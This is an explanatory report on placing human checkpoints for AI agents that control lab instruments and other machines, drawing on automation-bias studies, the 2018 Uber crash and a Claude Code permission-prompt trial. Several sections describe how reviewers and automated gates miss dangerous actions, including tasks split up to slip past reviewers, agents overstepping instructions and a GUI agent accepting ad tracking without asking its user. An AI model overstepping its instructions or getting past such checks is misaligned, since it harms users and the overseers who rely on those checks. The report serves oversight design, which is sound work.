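# Where to place human checkpoints when AI agents can trigger physical actions

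## The points at which a person can check an agent before a machine acts

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through other software. Many agents handle only text and code. Others now write programs for laboratory instruments, propose settings for industrial plants, pay for goods or order manufactured parts. Their work leads to physical events, which makes errors more serious. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) contrasts a false statement, which is merely undesirable, with a wrong command to a laboratory, which can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard.

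Most people who build such systems therefore want at least one checkpoint, a point where the agent's work waits for a person's decision or where a person can stop it. People have limited attention and can't monitor every possible point, so designers have to choose where to put checkpoints. The choice depends mostly on what a person can see at each point and how much time they have to look at it.

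### From goal to effect

Heating and mixing a sample is simple laboratory work, and agents have been doing it for some years. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that planned two chemical reactions and wrote the program that ran them on an Opentrons pipetting robot. The reactions took place in a tray of small wells on a heater-shaker, a paperback-sized device that warms the tray and shakes it in tight circles.

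Suppose a researcher gives an agent the goal "heat these samples to 75 °C and mix them for five minutes". The agent plans the steps: close the latch that holds the tray, warm the plate, shake, hold for 300 seconds, switch off. Then it writes a program. Opentrons' documentation contains a nearly identical program, a few lines of Python that set the heater to 75 °C and the shaker to 300 revolutions per minute, wait until the plate is warm and start a 300-second timer. When the program runs, the robot's software sends short commands to the heater-shaker one at a time. In Opentrons' *Heater-Shaker G-Codes*, `M104 S75` sets the target temperature and `M3 S300` sets the shaking speed. A controller, the small computer inside the device, receives each command and drives the actuators, here a heating element and a motor. The run produces warm, mixed samples and a record of what happened.

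Coscientist made an error at one of these stages when its first program used the wrong name for a heater-shaker function. The agent looked up the function in the documentation and corrected the line, and the program then ran. People moved the trays by hand but made no decisions. A program that set the temperature to 95 instead of 75 would have run without an error message, because the device accepts both temperatures. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, where software chooses and runs the experiments, calls this the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap", meaning that an AI model can produce a valid protocol that is physically dangerous to run. A human check should look for these dangerous but valid instructions, since ordinary software tests already catch misspelt function names.

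### The actuation boundary

The actuation boundary is the last point at which an instruction is still only data, before a machine moves, heats, pays or makes something. In the example, it falls after the controller receives `M104 S75` and before current flows into the heating element. Engineers tend to put their safeguards slightly earlier, at the driver, the software that translates general commands into the language of one instrument. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory system built this way. Engineers review each driver in advance. The agent may pick commands from the driver's list and fill in values, but it cannot rewrite the driver during an experiment. Before anything reaches the hardware, the system checks that the command exists, the inputs are complete and of the right type, and the values are within the allowed range.

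Ordinary software also has boundaries, such as the one between a draft and a published web page. Crossing one by mistake can be expensive, but a team with a backup can often restore the earlier version, whereas no one can undo heating a protein.

The less obvious difference is delay. According to Opentrons' *Product Specifications*, the heater-shaker warms by 10 °C a minute, so heating from a room temperature of 25 °C to 75 °C takes at least five minutes. Opentrons' *Heater-Shaker Module* warns that the robot does not switch the device off when a program ends, and that the user has to do so separately after cancelling a program. A person who cancels a program may therefore stop the pipetting but leave the heater on.

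Every run also uses up sample, reagent and plastic tips, and wears the motor slightly. The plate can reach 95 °C and seriously burn people nearby, and the latch can pinch their fingers. An agent that works from text can't see whether someone's hand is on the bench, and it may not know what is in the wells. The same command, `M104 S75`, is harmless if the wells hold water but a bad idea if they hold acetone, which boils at 56 °C.

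### Where a checkpoint can go

There are six places along this sequence where a person can reasonably intervene.

| Place | What the person can see | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Rules set beforehand | General limits, such as "never above 80 °C"; no actual experiment yet | Days, since no work is waiting |
| Plan | The whole intended course: samples, temperatures, order of steps; not the code | Minutes to hours, while the agent waits |
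| Program | Every line and value; not what is on the bench that day | Minutes to hours, growing with the program's length |
| Single command | One instruction, usually without its neighbours | Seconds in practice, because all work has halted |
| Supervision during the action | Live readings and the machine itself | For heating, a little over two minutes until the plate is hot to the touch; for shaking, a few seconds |
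| Release of the result | What actually happened | As long as the sample keeps |

A person can check the rules, the plan, the program or a single command before the instruction crosses the actuation boundary. Supervision starts once it has crossed. At release, a person can decide only what happens next, such as whether the sample goes to another instrument or into the bin.

A standing rule is a permission or limit that a person sets beforehand and software later applies without asking. In plan approval, a person approves the whole course of action before any of it runs. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) combined the two. Its agent ran an instrument that separates mixtures and identifies the molecules in them, to find which oxidant yielded the most of a dye. A researcher gave a single approval covering the objective, the method, the injection volume,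 the number of injections and the permitted wells, switched on execution as a separate step, and kept an emergency stop. In the first 52 minutes the software automatically refused 12 requests, one of them because the researcher had not yet enabled execution. Later the agent worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results.

The trial got a lot of work from a few minutes of human attention, but it also exposed a gap in the approval procedure. About 20 minutes after giving approval, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface offered no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was made directly in the database, bypassing the approval procedure. Nothing went wrong as a result, but a limit is a weaker safeguard if people can change it without approval.

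Per-action approval, in which a person approves or rejects each command before it runs, is the last possible checkpoint before a machine acts. Ren and colleagues suggest it for higher-risk commands, those that move instruments, apply voltage, heat a reactor or consume samples. Such commands make up a large part of a laboratory robot's work, so approval requests could pile up quickly.

During the action, according to Opentrons' *Software Control*, the Opentrons app shows target and current temperature, shaking speed and latch position, with a warning banner above 49 °C. Heating is slow enough for a supervisor to notice a wrong number and act, but shaking reaches full speed in seconds, too fast for a supervisor to prevent much. For cases like that, builders use an automated gate, which is software outside the agent that allows or blocks each action, or refers it to a person. Opentrons' software,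 for example, returns an error if a program tries to open the latch while the tray is shaking. An interlock provides stronger protection because it is a device or circuit that prevents a dangerous machine state whatever any person or agent commands.

A reviewer gets the fullest view of a run only after the machine has acted. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a reconstruction of each run that matches each line of code with video of the robot and the history of every well. A reviewer could use it to see exactly which line of code caused which sample to overheat.

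### Three ways a check can fail

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, over other available evidence. When the heater-shaker receives `M104 S75`, it replies "OK" only to acknowledge the command. A technician who logs the sample as heated because of that "OK", even though the app displays the actual temperature, shows automation bias. People can defer to plans in a similar way, and they do so more when the plans look more competent.

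Rubber-stamping is approving requests out of habit, without examining them. For example, an agent might ask a person for approval before each heating step. The person approves forty requests to warm a tray of cell cultures to 37 °C, then approves the forty-first without noticing that it is for 73 °C, which kills the cells.

Decomposition is the division of a task into steps whose combined effect cannot be seen in any one of them. It can be deliberate, as when someone splits up a harmful job to get it past a reviewer, but it also happens by accident. Suppose one program heats a device's plate to 95 °C and leaves the heater on, and a separate clean-up instruction tells a technician to switch the device off at the power button. Both requests look routine. Opentrons' *Safety Information and Regulatory Compliance* explains that the red status light shows that the plate is hot, and that cutting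 the power turns the light off. The next person could then be burned because the light is no longer there to warn them. Someone reviewing one command at a time has almost no chance of catching this, but someone reviewing the whole plan has a fair chance if both steps appear in it.

### Why a good reviewer learns to say yes

Arithmetic explains much of rubber-stamping, even though it looks like a failure of character. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer or gate stops, and a false stop is a safe action that the reviewer or gate blocks. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an agent's actions is dangerous, and a reviewer stops 90% of dangerous actions and 3% of safe ones, which most people would consider good.

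Over 10,000 actions, 10 are dangerous. The reviewer stops 9 and misses 1. Of the 9,990 safe actions the reviewer stops 3%, or about 300. That makes roughly 33 false stops for each true one. In general, if *p* is the share of dangerous actions, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of safe actions stopped, then

false stops per true stop = *f* (1 − *p*) / (*c p*).

There are many false stops per true stop because *p*, in the denominator, is small. To get down to one false stop per true stop at the same catch rate, the reviewer could block only about 1 safe action in 1,100.

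The reviewer's day-to-day feedback all encourages approval. About 97 of every 100 refusals turn out to be wrong, and each causes a delay and probably requires an explanation to whoever was waiting. An approval almost never causes a visible problem. Someone who approved all 10,000 requests unread would be right 99.9% of the time, compared with 97% for the careful reviewer, and would finish much earlier. That person would also let through 10 dangerous actions instead of 1, but the difference may take months to show.

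Although telling reviewers to concentrate does not change *p*, moving the checkpoint can if they then see a smaller and more dangerous set of actions.

### Where builders put checks now

Agent software mostly follows three patterns for involving people, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026). It may pause for approval before every consequential action, act and show a person the outcome before committing it, or run unattended until a risk signal, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, triggers a request for help. Reviewing the outcome works for code, which can stay in a draft until someone has read it, but much less well for heating a sample, because the sample has already been heated by the time anyone reviews it.

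The approval gate in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) is one way to decide which actions reach a person. It first applies rules that forbid actions, then rules that permit them, and sends only the remaining actions to a person. It sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage an error would do.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 production systems as of April 2026. All 21 keep a person involved in some form. Sixteen let users restrict what the agent can reach, 15 ask for approval at run time and 14 accept written policies. The survey criticizes run-time approval because one request to restructure a piece of code can produce dozens of prompts, and users become "OK-button machines".

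Published recipes for longer unattended work use human approval more sparingly. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) examined 50 "loops", reusable specifications that let an agent work, check its own result and repeat. Human approval appears in 36% of them, mostly where an action is destructive, touches a live system, spends money or reaches outside parties. The loops were classified by hand and are not a random sample. They come from one public catalogue, so the 36% describes only that catalogue.

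Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents built on its Claude models, from late 2025 and early 2026. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are rough because Claude classified the actions one at a time, often without knowing whether an action was real or simulated. In Anthropic's coding agent, new users let everything run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to supervising the agent as it works, which is suitable for a physical machine only if it moves slowly enough for a person to interrupt it.

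Suppose that software could reliably pick out the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible, and that these included all the dangerous actions in the earlier example. A gate on irreversible actions would then send a person 8 requests per 1,000 actions, 1 of them dangerous, and the same reviewer would make about one false stop for every four true ones. Both assumptions are optimistic, but the bigger problem is that irreversible actions are common in physical work. A robot that dispenses and heats does something irreversible every few seconds. Sorting by reversibility would again send nearly every action to the reviewer, so the gate has to sort mainly by the likely size of the damage.

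*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of research on heating and cooling in buildings, found that language models issued commands on their own only where the stakes were low, such as in setting comfort temperatures. Where equipment safety or occupants' health was at stake, the models only gave advice, or a person reviewed their output first.

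## Watching automation at work: flight-simulator experiments and the 2018 Uber crash

A person supervising an action as it happens has the last chance to prevent harm, and usually the least time to act. Laboratory agents are too new to have produced much evidence of how well people do this. Aviation has produced a good deal of evidence, because pilots have worked with autopilots and warning computers for decades. Investigators of a fatal 2018 crash involving a self-driving test car were also able to reconstruct, second by second, what the software and its supervisor were doing.

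### Missed events and false prompts

Psychologists who study automation bias distinguish two errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because an automated aid failed to report it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite contradictory readings from other instruments.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in a 1999 paper. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), it was the first study to directly compare cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred on a marker, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a point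 on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a false instruction on six others. Students without the aid missed 3% of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 41%. Those with the aid followed its false instructions 65% of the time, although the instruments on the same screen showed that the instructions were wrong. Only one student followed none of the six, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

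The aid still raised the overall score, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89. Per 100 events, students got about 11 more right where the aid gave the correct instruction, but about 2 fewer where it was silent and 4 fewer where it was wrong. The aid is therefore worth using if all mistakes are equally serious, but it does more harm than good if the mistakes people make when it fails are more than about 1.8 times as serious as ordinary ones, which is easy to imagine around machines that heat or cut things or carry people.

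Distrusting the aid gave the students little protection. They thought it announced events correctly about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, but they relied on it anyway. Those who felt it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that chatbot providers warn users of possible mistakes and advise them to check important information, which is much the same warning the students had received.

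These were undergraduates earning course credit on a simple simulator, so the exact rates probably don't carry over to trained operators.

### Pilots, pairs and warnings

But trained operators make the same kinds of error. Aviation Today describes trials in which pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. They were reminded beforehand that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. In flight, the display showed a false fire warning, and virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

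*Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that when pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. Similarly, a supervisor who sincerely reports having checked the temperature may not have done so. A log of which readings the supervisor opened would be better evidence than the supervisor's own report.

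The study also tested accountability, but imposing it on the pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors, though careful people may be more inclined to report that feeling. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found lower rates of automation bias among students who were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. It is hard to tell whether the people or the experiments explain the difference. Professional pilots already answer for their flying, so the experiment may have added little accountability.

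Adding a second person is another obvious remedy, but in a test described in Skitka's report, pairs did no better than individuals at catching unannounced events or rejecting false instructions. The test used the same simulator with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped watch for events and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. On average, the students missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six false instructions.

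If the two people in a pair had watched independently, each missing about 31% of the events, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time. The pairs showed nothing like that improvement. One reason may be that both people relied on the same aid to flag events, so both tended to miss the ones it failed to flag. Another possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. Skitka cites earlier work in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. The multiplication problems must have contributed too, and a second person with no other duties might have helped more. Still, any check that depends on a second person, such as payment approval at many banks, is weaker than it looks if both people rely on the same screen.

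The experiment also varied the instructions. Some students were told that they *could* verify the aid's directions, others that they *must*, and a third group heard about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every direction. Neither the word nor the order to verify measurably reduced errors. Explaining the errors cut the average number of false directions followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but students in that group still followed 43% of them and missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. Training may therefore make people more sceptical of what an agent proposes without helping them notice what it has left out.

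### Attention and practice

Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" reflects a misunderstanding, because several different mechanisms can produce the same error. These results may therefore have causes other than laziness. Alberdi et al. also warn that the usual responses, more training or new procedures, do not address all of the causes.

The best-known account of the mechanism comes from a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey. They explain complacency, the poor monitoring of an automated system, mainly by how people divide their attention. It makes sense for a person with several tasks to give less attention to one that a machine is handling well. Usually nothing bad happens, so the person gives it a little less next time. The joystick in Skitka's simulator and the co-pilot's multiplication problems both competed for attention in this way. Parasuraman and Manzey found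 the effect in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. They also noted that a person can look straight at a display without taking in what it shows.

If supervisors look less after each uneventful hour, they will look least when the machine is very reliable. Earlier vigilance research supports this, finding that people detect failures less well in systems that rarely fail. An agent that improves from one error in 100 actions to one in 10,000 is much safer on its own, but its supervisor catches a smaller share of the remaining errors. A designer who assumes that this share stays the same will overestimate the safety of the whole system.

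Bainbridge had described a slower kind of decline in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill and a current picture of what the machine is doing. The operator used to maintain both by doing the work, but automation removes that practice. The takeover is also likely to come at an unusual moment, when the operator needs more skill than before. Bainbridge added that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it.

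There is some evidence of this kind of loss among pilots. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) describes a study in which those who relied heavily on automation could lose the critical thinking they need in unexpected situations. The evidence for AI agents is newer and less direct. Mitchell and colleagues collect studies in which experienced developers trust that a coding agent will do what its plan says, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. These findings don't establish that agents have eroded anyone's skill, because they come from a position paper and developers have always taken shortcuts. But the mechanism is plausible in a laboratory, where a technician who has never had to choose a heating temperature will struggle to see that an agent has chosen a bad one.

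In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on how the degree of automation affects human performance. With more automation, routine performance improved, but people recovered less well when the automation failed and had a poorer grasp of what was going on. These losses were most likely once automation went beyond helping people interpret information and began to select actions. Agents that write instrument code or buy goods are well past that point. If the finding carries over to them, their supervisors will see good routine results but be poorly prepared to step in when needed.

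### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was driving itself, and one employee, the operator, was in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had the car's data and video of the operator's face, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out the last few seconds before the crash. Lidar, which appears in the table, is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

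| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her about 350 feet ahead; software classes her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects her; software classes her as "other" and assumes that she is stationary | Looking down |
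| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classes her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classes her as a bicycle fully in the car's path; recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up at the road |
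| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control, at 39 mph | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | No longer driving | Brakes |

The operator's video-streaming account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console where she had put the phone. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash.

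An attentive driver would probably have prevented the death. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the pedestrian was then in plain view under the streetlights. The NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. The operator looked up about one second before impact.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Watching television at the wheel could instead have been ordinary misconduct, which the experiments on attention don't explain, and one crash can't settle the question. But she had driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode and had received a performance award a few months earlier. Other operators were breaking rules too. Uber caught 18 of them violating its phone rule between April 2017 and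 February 2018, although it checked the videos infrequently and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Loss of skill seems to have played no part, since the investigators ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors.

### How the operator became the last defence

The software had detected something in the road 4.4 seconds before it recognised an emergency. It lost most of that time because it discarded the record of where an object had been whenever it changed the object's classification, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, because it trained its operators to watch for them.

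Uber chose the one-second suppression because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. When an emergency called for hard braking, the software waited for a second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber was therefore relying on the operator to handle the problem of false stops described in the previous section, but the software gave no alert when the second began.

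After the second had passed, the car would brake as hard as its settings allowed if that could still prevent the collision. If it couldn't, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

The Volvo also had factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled both whenever its own software was driving, because its radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking 1.4 seconds before. Even when the driver did nothing, the simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations came from the manufacturer and assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research,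 a British testing organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with its radar on a different frequency and Volvo's braking switched on. It also phased out the one-second suppression and let the software brake hard to reduce the force of a crash. Each change made the outcome depend less on where the operator was looking.

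A check during an action can work only if

time to notice + time to decide and act + time for the machine to stop < time until harm.

The heater-shaker from the previous section warms slowly enough to leave time to intervene: a supervisor who looks away for 26.5 seconds misses a rise of about 4 °C. A car at 44 mph travels more than 500 metres in that time. For fast machines, the first term is the one that fails, and designers have the least control over it because it depends on a person's attention after many uneventful hours. An earlier alert can shorten it. In Tempe, a message such as "unidentified object ahead" 5.2 seconds before impact might have made the operator look up in time, though operators would soon learn to ignore such messages if the car sent one for every uncertain object. An automatic stop that doesn't need the person avoids that trade-off, provided that its own false stops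 are tolerable.

### How general is the bias?

People do not always defer to machines, however. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 studies of people using AI to analyse data and make decisions. Many studies in this field found automation bias, but others found little or none, and findings on its size and causes varied. Results were also mixed for domain experts, such as clinicians, even among studies in which the software suggests one answer and the person decides. Some overloaded users avoid the AI altogether, and the survey found no good explanation of why some people defer to AI and others avoid it.

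Experts might be expected to do better at their own work because they can often decide from the raw data, as a doctor can from a patient's measurements, and so have less need for an explanation from the software. This helps someone reviewing an agent's plan at a desk. It helps less when the expert has seconds to act or is watching several things at once, and the airline pilots with the false fire warning were experts too.

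Experience only partly protected radiologists from an AI's mistakes in an experiment described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*. They read mammograms with an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to be wrong on some of them. On those scans, the accuracy of inexperienced and moderately experienced radiologists fell from around 80% to about 22%. That of very experienced radiologists fell from nearly 80% to 45%, so they still got more than half of those scans wrong with the images in front of them.

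A larger experiment, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, suggests that the design of the task matters as well. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people review an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. The researchers varied the quality of the first few suggestions, whether participants had to correct the errors they flagged, and whether good performance earned extra money. Requiring corrections made people less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. The strongest predictor of performance was a person's attitude to AI. Sceptics found more errors, and people with favourable views of automation accepted more of them.

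The effect of required corrections matters for checkpoint design because reviewers who reject something are often asked to explain why or fix it, which makes rejecting more work than approving. A laboratory could instead let the reviewer stop a run with one click and give the repair to someone else. Labelling data is very different from supervising a robot, so this is worth testing before anyone relies on it.

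### Supervising an agent on a screen

Of these studies, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to the supervision of a modern agent. It tested how agents that operate a computer through its screen, clicking and typing as a person would, coped with 16 kinds of dark pattern on web pages. A dark pattern is a design that manipulates users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a box already ticked for an unwanted extra. Such agents shop and make bookings, so a wrong click can have a physical effect, such as the delivery of goods.

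The study first ran six agents by themselves. They often failed to recognise the manipulation, and even when they mentioned it in their written reasoning, they tended to continue with the task. One agent, while subscribing to a content creator, wrongly concluded that the subscription required personalised advertising and agreed to it without asking the user. The agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer ones may well do better.

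In the second part, the researchers compared the best of these agents with people doing the same tasks, and with people supervising the agent. A supervisor could watch each step, take over at any time and then let the agent continue. People supervising the agent avoided more dark patterns than the agent did alone. People tended to fail through habit and mental shortcuts, and agents through gaps in their procedure, so each had some chance of catching what the other missed.

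The supervised teams still fell for some of the designs. Tang and colleagues found that supervising increased mental workload and narrowed attention, and that the interface gave supervisors too little control. Narrowed attention is a particular problem when an agent works on a screen, because a supervisor who follows its clicks will tend to look where it is working, while the box that needs unticking may be somewhere the agent never clicks. This is the same omission error as in the flight simulator. A supervisor is more likely to avoid it with a list of things to check, such as the total price, the quantity and the delivery address, written before the agent starts.

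## Approving every command: the Claude Code trial of 1,053 testers

Per-action approval removes the time pressure that makes supervision so hard, because nothing runs until a person answers. A reviewer can spend ten seconds or ten minutes on a request to heat a plate to 75 °C, but the pause protects people only if reviewers use it to check the request. A large trial in software development tested whether they do. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have had to answer approval requests dozens or hundreds of times a day.

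### One dangerous prompt per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

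Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automated gate, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the gate's rate stayed flat. This decline fits older research on permission prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Dhanorkar et al., 2026) summarizes that research as showing that people can see a request without understanding it and that they pay less attention to repeated warnings. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start.

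Even near the start of a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Uninformative prompts are probably part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). The study gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

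### How the gate decides

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the gate always lets the agent read and search files. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, on the grounds that users can review those edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a language model used only to allow or block each action.

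The classifier works in two passes. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and blocks uncertain cases. The second reasons at more length about whatever the first has flagged. Both passes receive the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might bias the decision, or the output of tools, where an attacker could hide instructions. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking a person.

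The classifier's second pass cut false stops from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff. But it also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but accepted too weak a sign of consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

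By the formula from the first section, if 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, a gate that catches 89% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of safe ones makes between four and five false stops for each true one. The careful human reviewer in that section made 33 false stops for each true one. The comparison is rough, because the two rates for the gate come from different sets of actions. False stops also do little harm in software, where the agent usually tries something else within seconds, but a robot that halts between adding a reagent and heating the mixture may ruin the sample.

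### What a person adds to the gate

Anthropic also reported that the gate blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the gate allowed. The other numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Gate blocked | Gate allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the gate can stop a command by refusing it, together they stop 943 of the 1,053. Adding the person raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, or about one extra dangerous command stopped for every 175. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, someone has to answer about 175,000 prompts to stop one that the gate would have missed. At five seconds a prompt, that takes about 240 hours.

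A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the gate allowed. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the gate's, they would have refused about 16, and chance would rarely produce a shortfall that large. Commands that the gate allows seem to look harmless to people too, much as the pairs in the flight simulator tended to miss the same unannounced events.

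But the overlap matters less than the testers' low catch rate. Fully independent testers would have raised the total only to 90.5%, whereas an independent reviewer with a catch rate of 60% would have raised it to 95.6%. These calculations also assume that people review just as carefully when they know a gate is in place, but research on automation bias suggests they would be less careful.

It matters even more whether the person or the gate makes the final decision. If the gate only asks a person about each command it flags, a dangerous command stops only when both object, which happened 137 times in the trial, or 13%. Letting the person overrule the gate would therefore have cut the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89% to 13%. Real reviewers would probably do better, because they would see far fewer prompts and would know that the command had been flagged. Still, a gate loses some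 of its protection when a hurried person can approve commands it would have blocked. Auto mode has this weakness in a mild form, because it returns control to the user after repeated blocks, just when the agent has been proposing the most doubtful actions.

### What users do with real prompts

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. That rate alone can't establish rubber-stamping, because most commands are safe and deserve approval. The careful reviewer in the first section also approved about 97% of requests, while catching 90% of dangerous actions. It is more telling that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that about half of active command-line users have written standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt.

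Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them and 3% of single requests, but this gap doesn't show that people are better at spotting danger in a plan. The rejections include refusals of harmless proposals, since a user may turn down a plan because it does too much, uses the wrong tool or doesn't do what they asked. A plan also gives the reader more to object to. If a user would object to any given step 3% of the time, a plan of 16 such steps would draw at least one objection 39% of the time, even if the user read each step no more closely than a single request. Comparing detection would require planting dangerous steps in plans, as the trial did in prompts.

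The 39% suggests that people engage with plans, which they must do to catch anything, but engagement isn't enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents that wrote code. They tested the code and looked over the results, but not in ways that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

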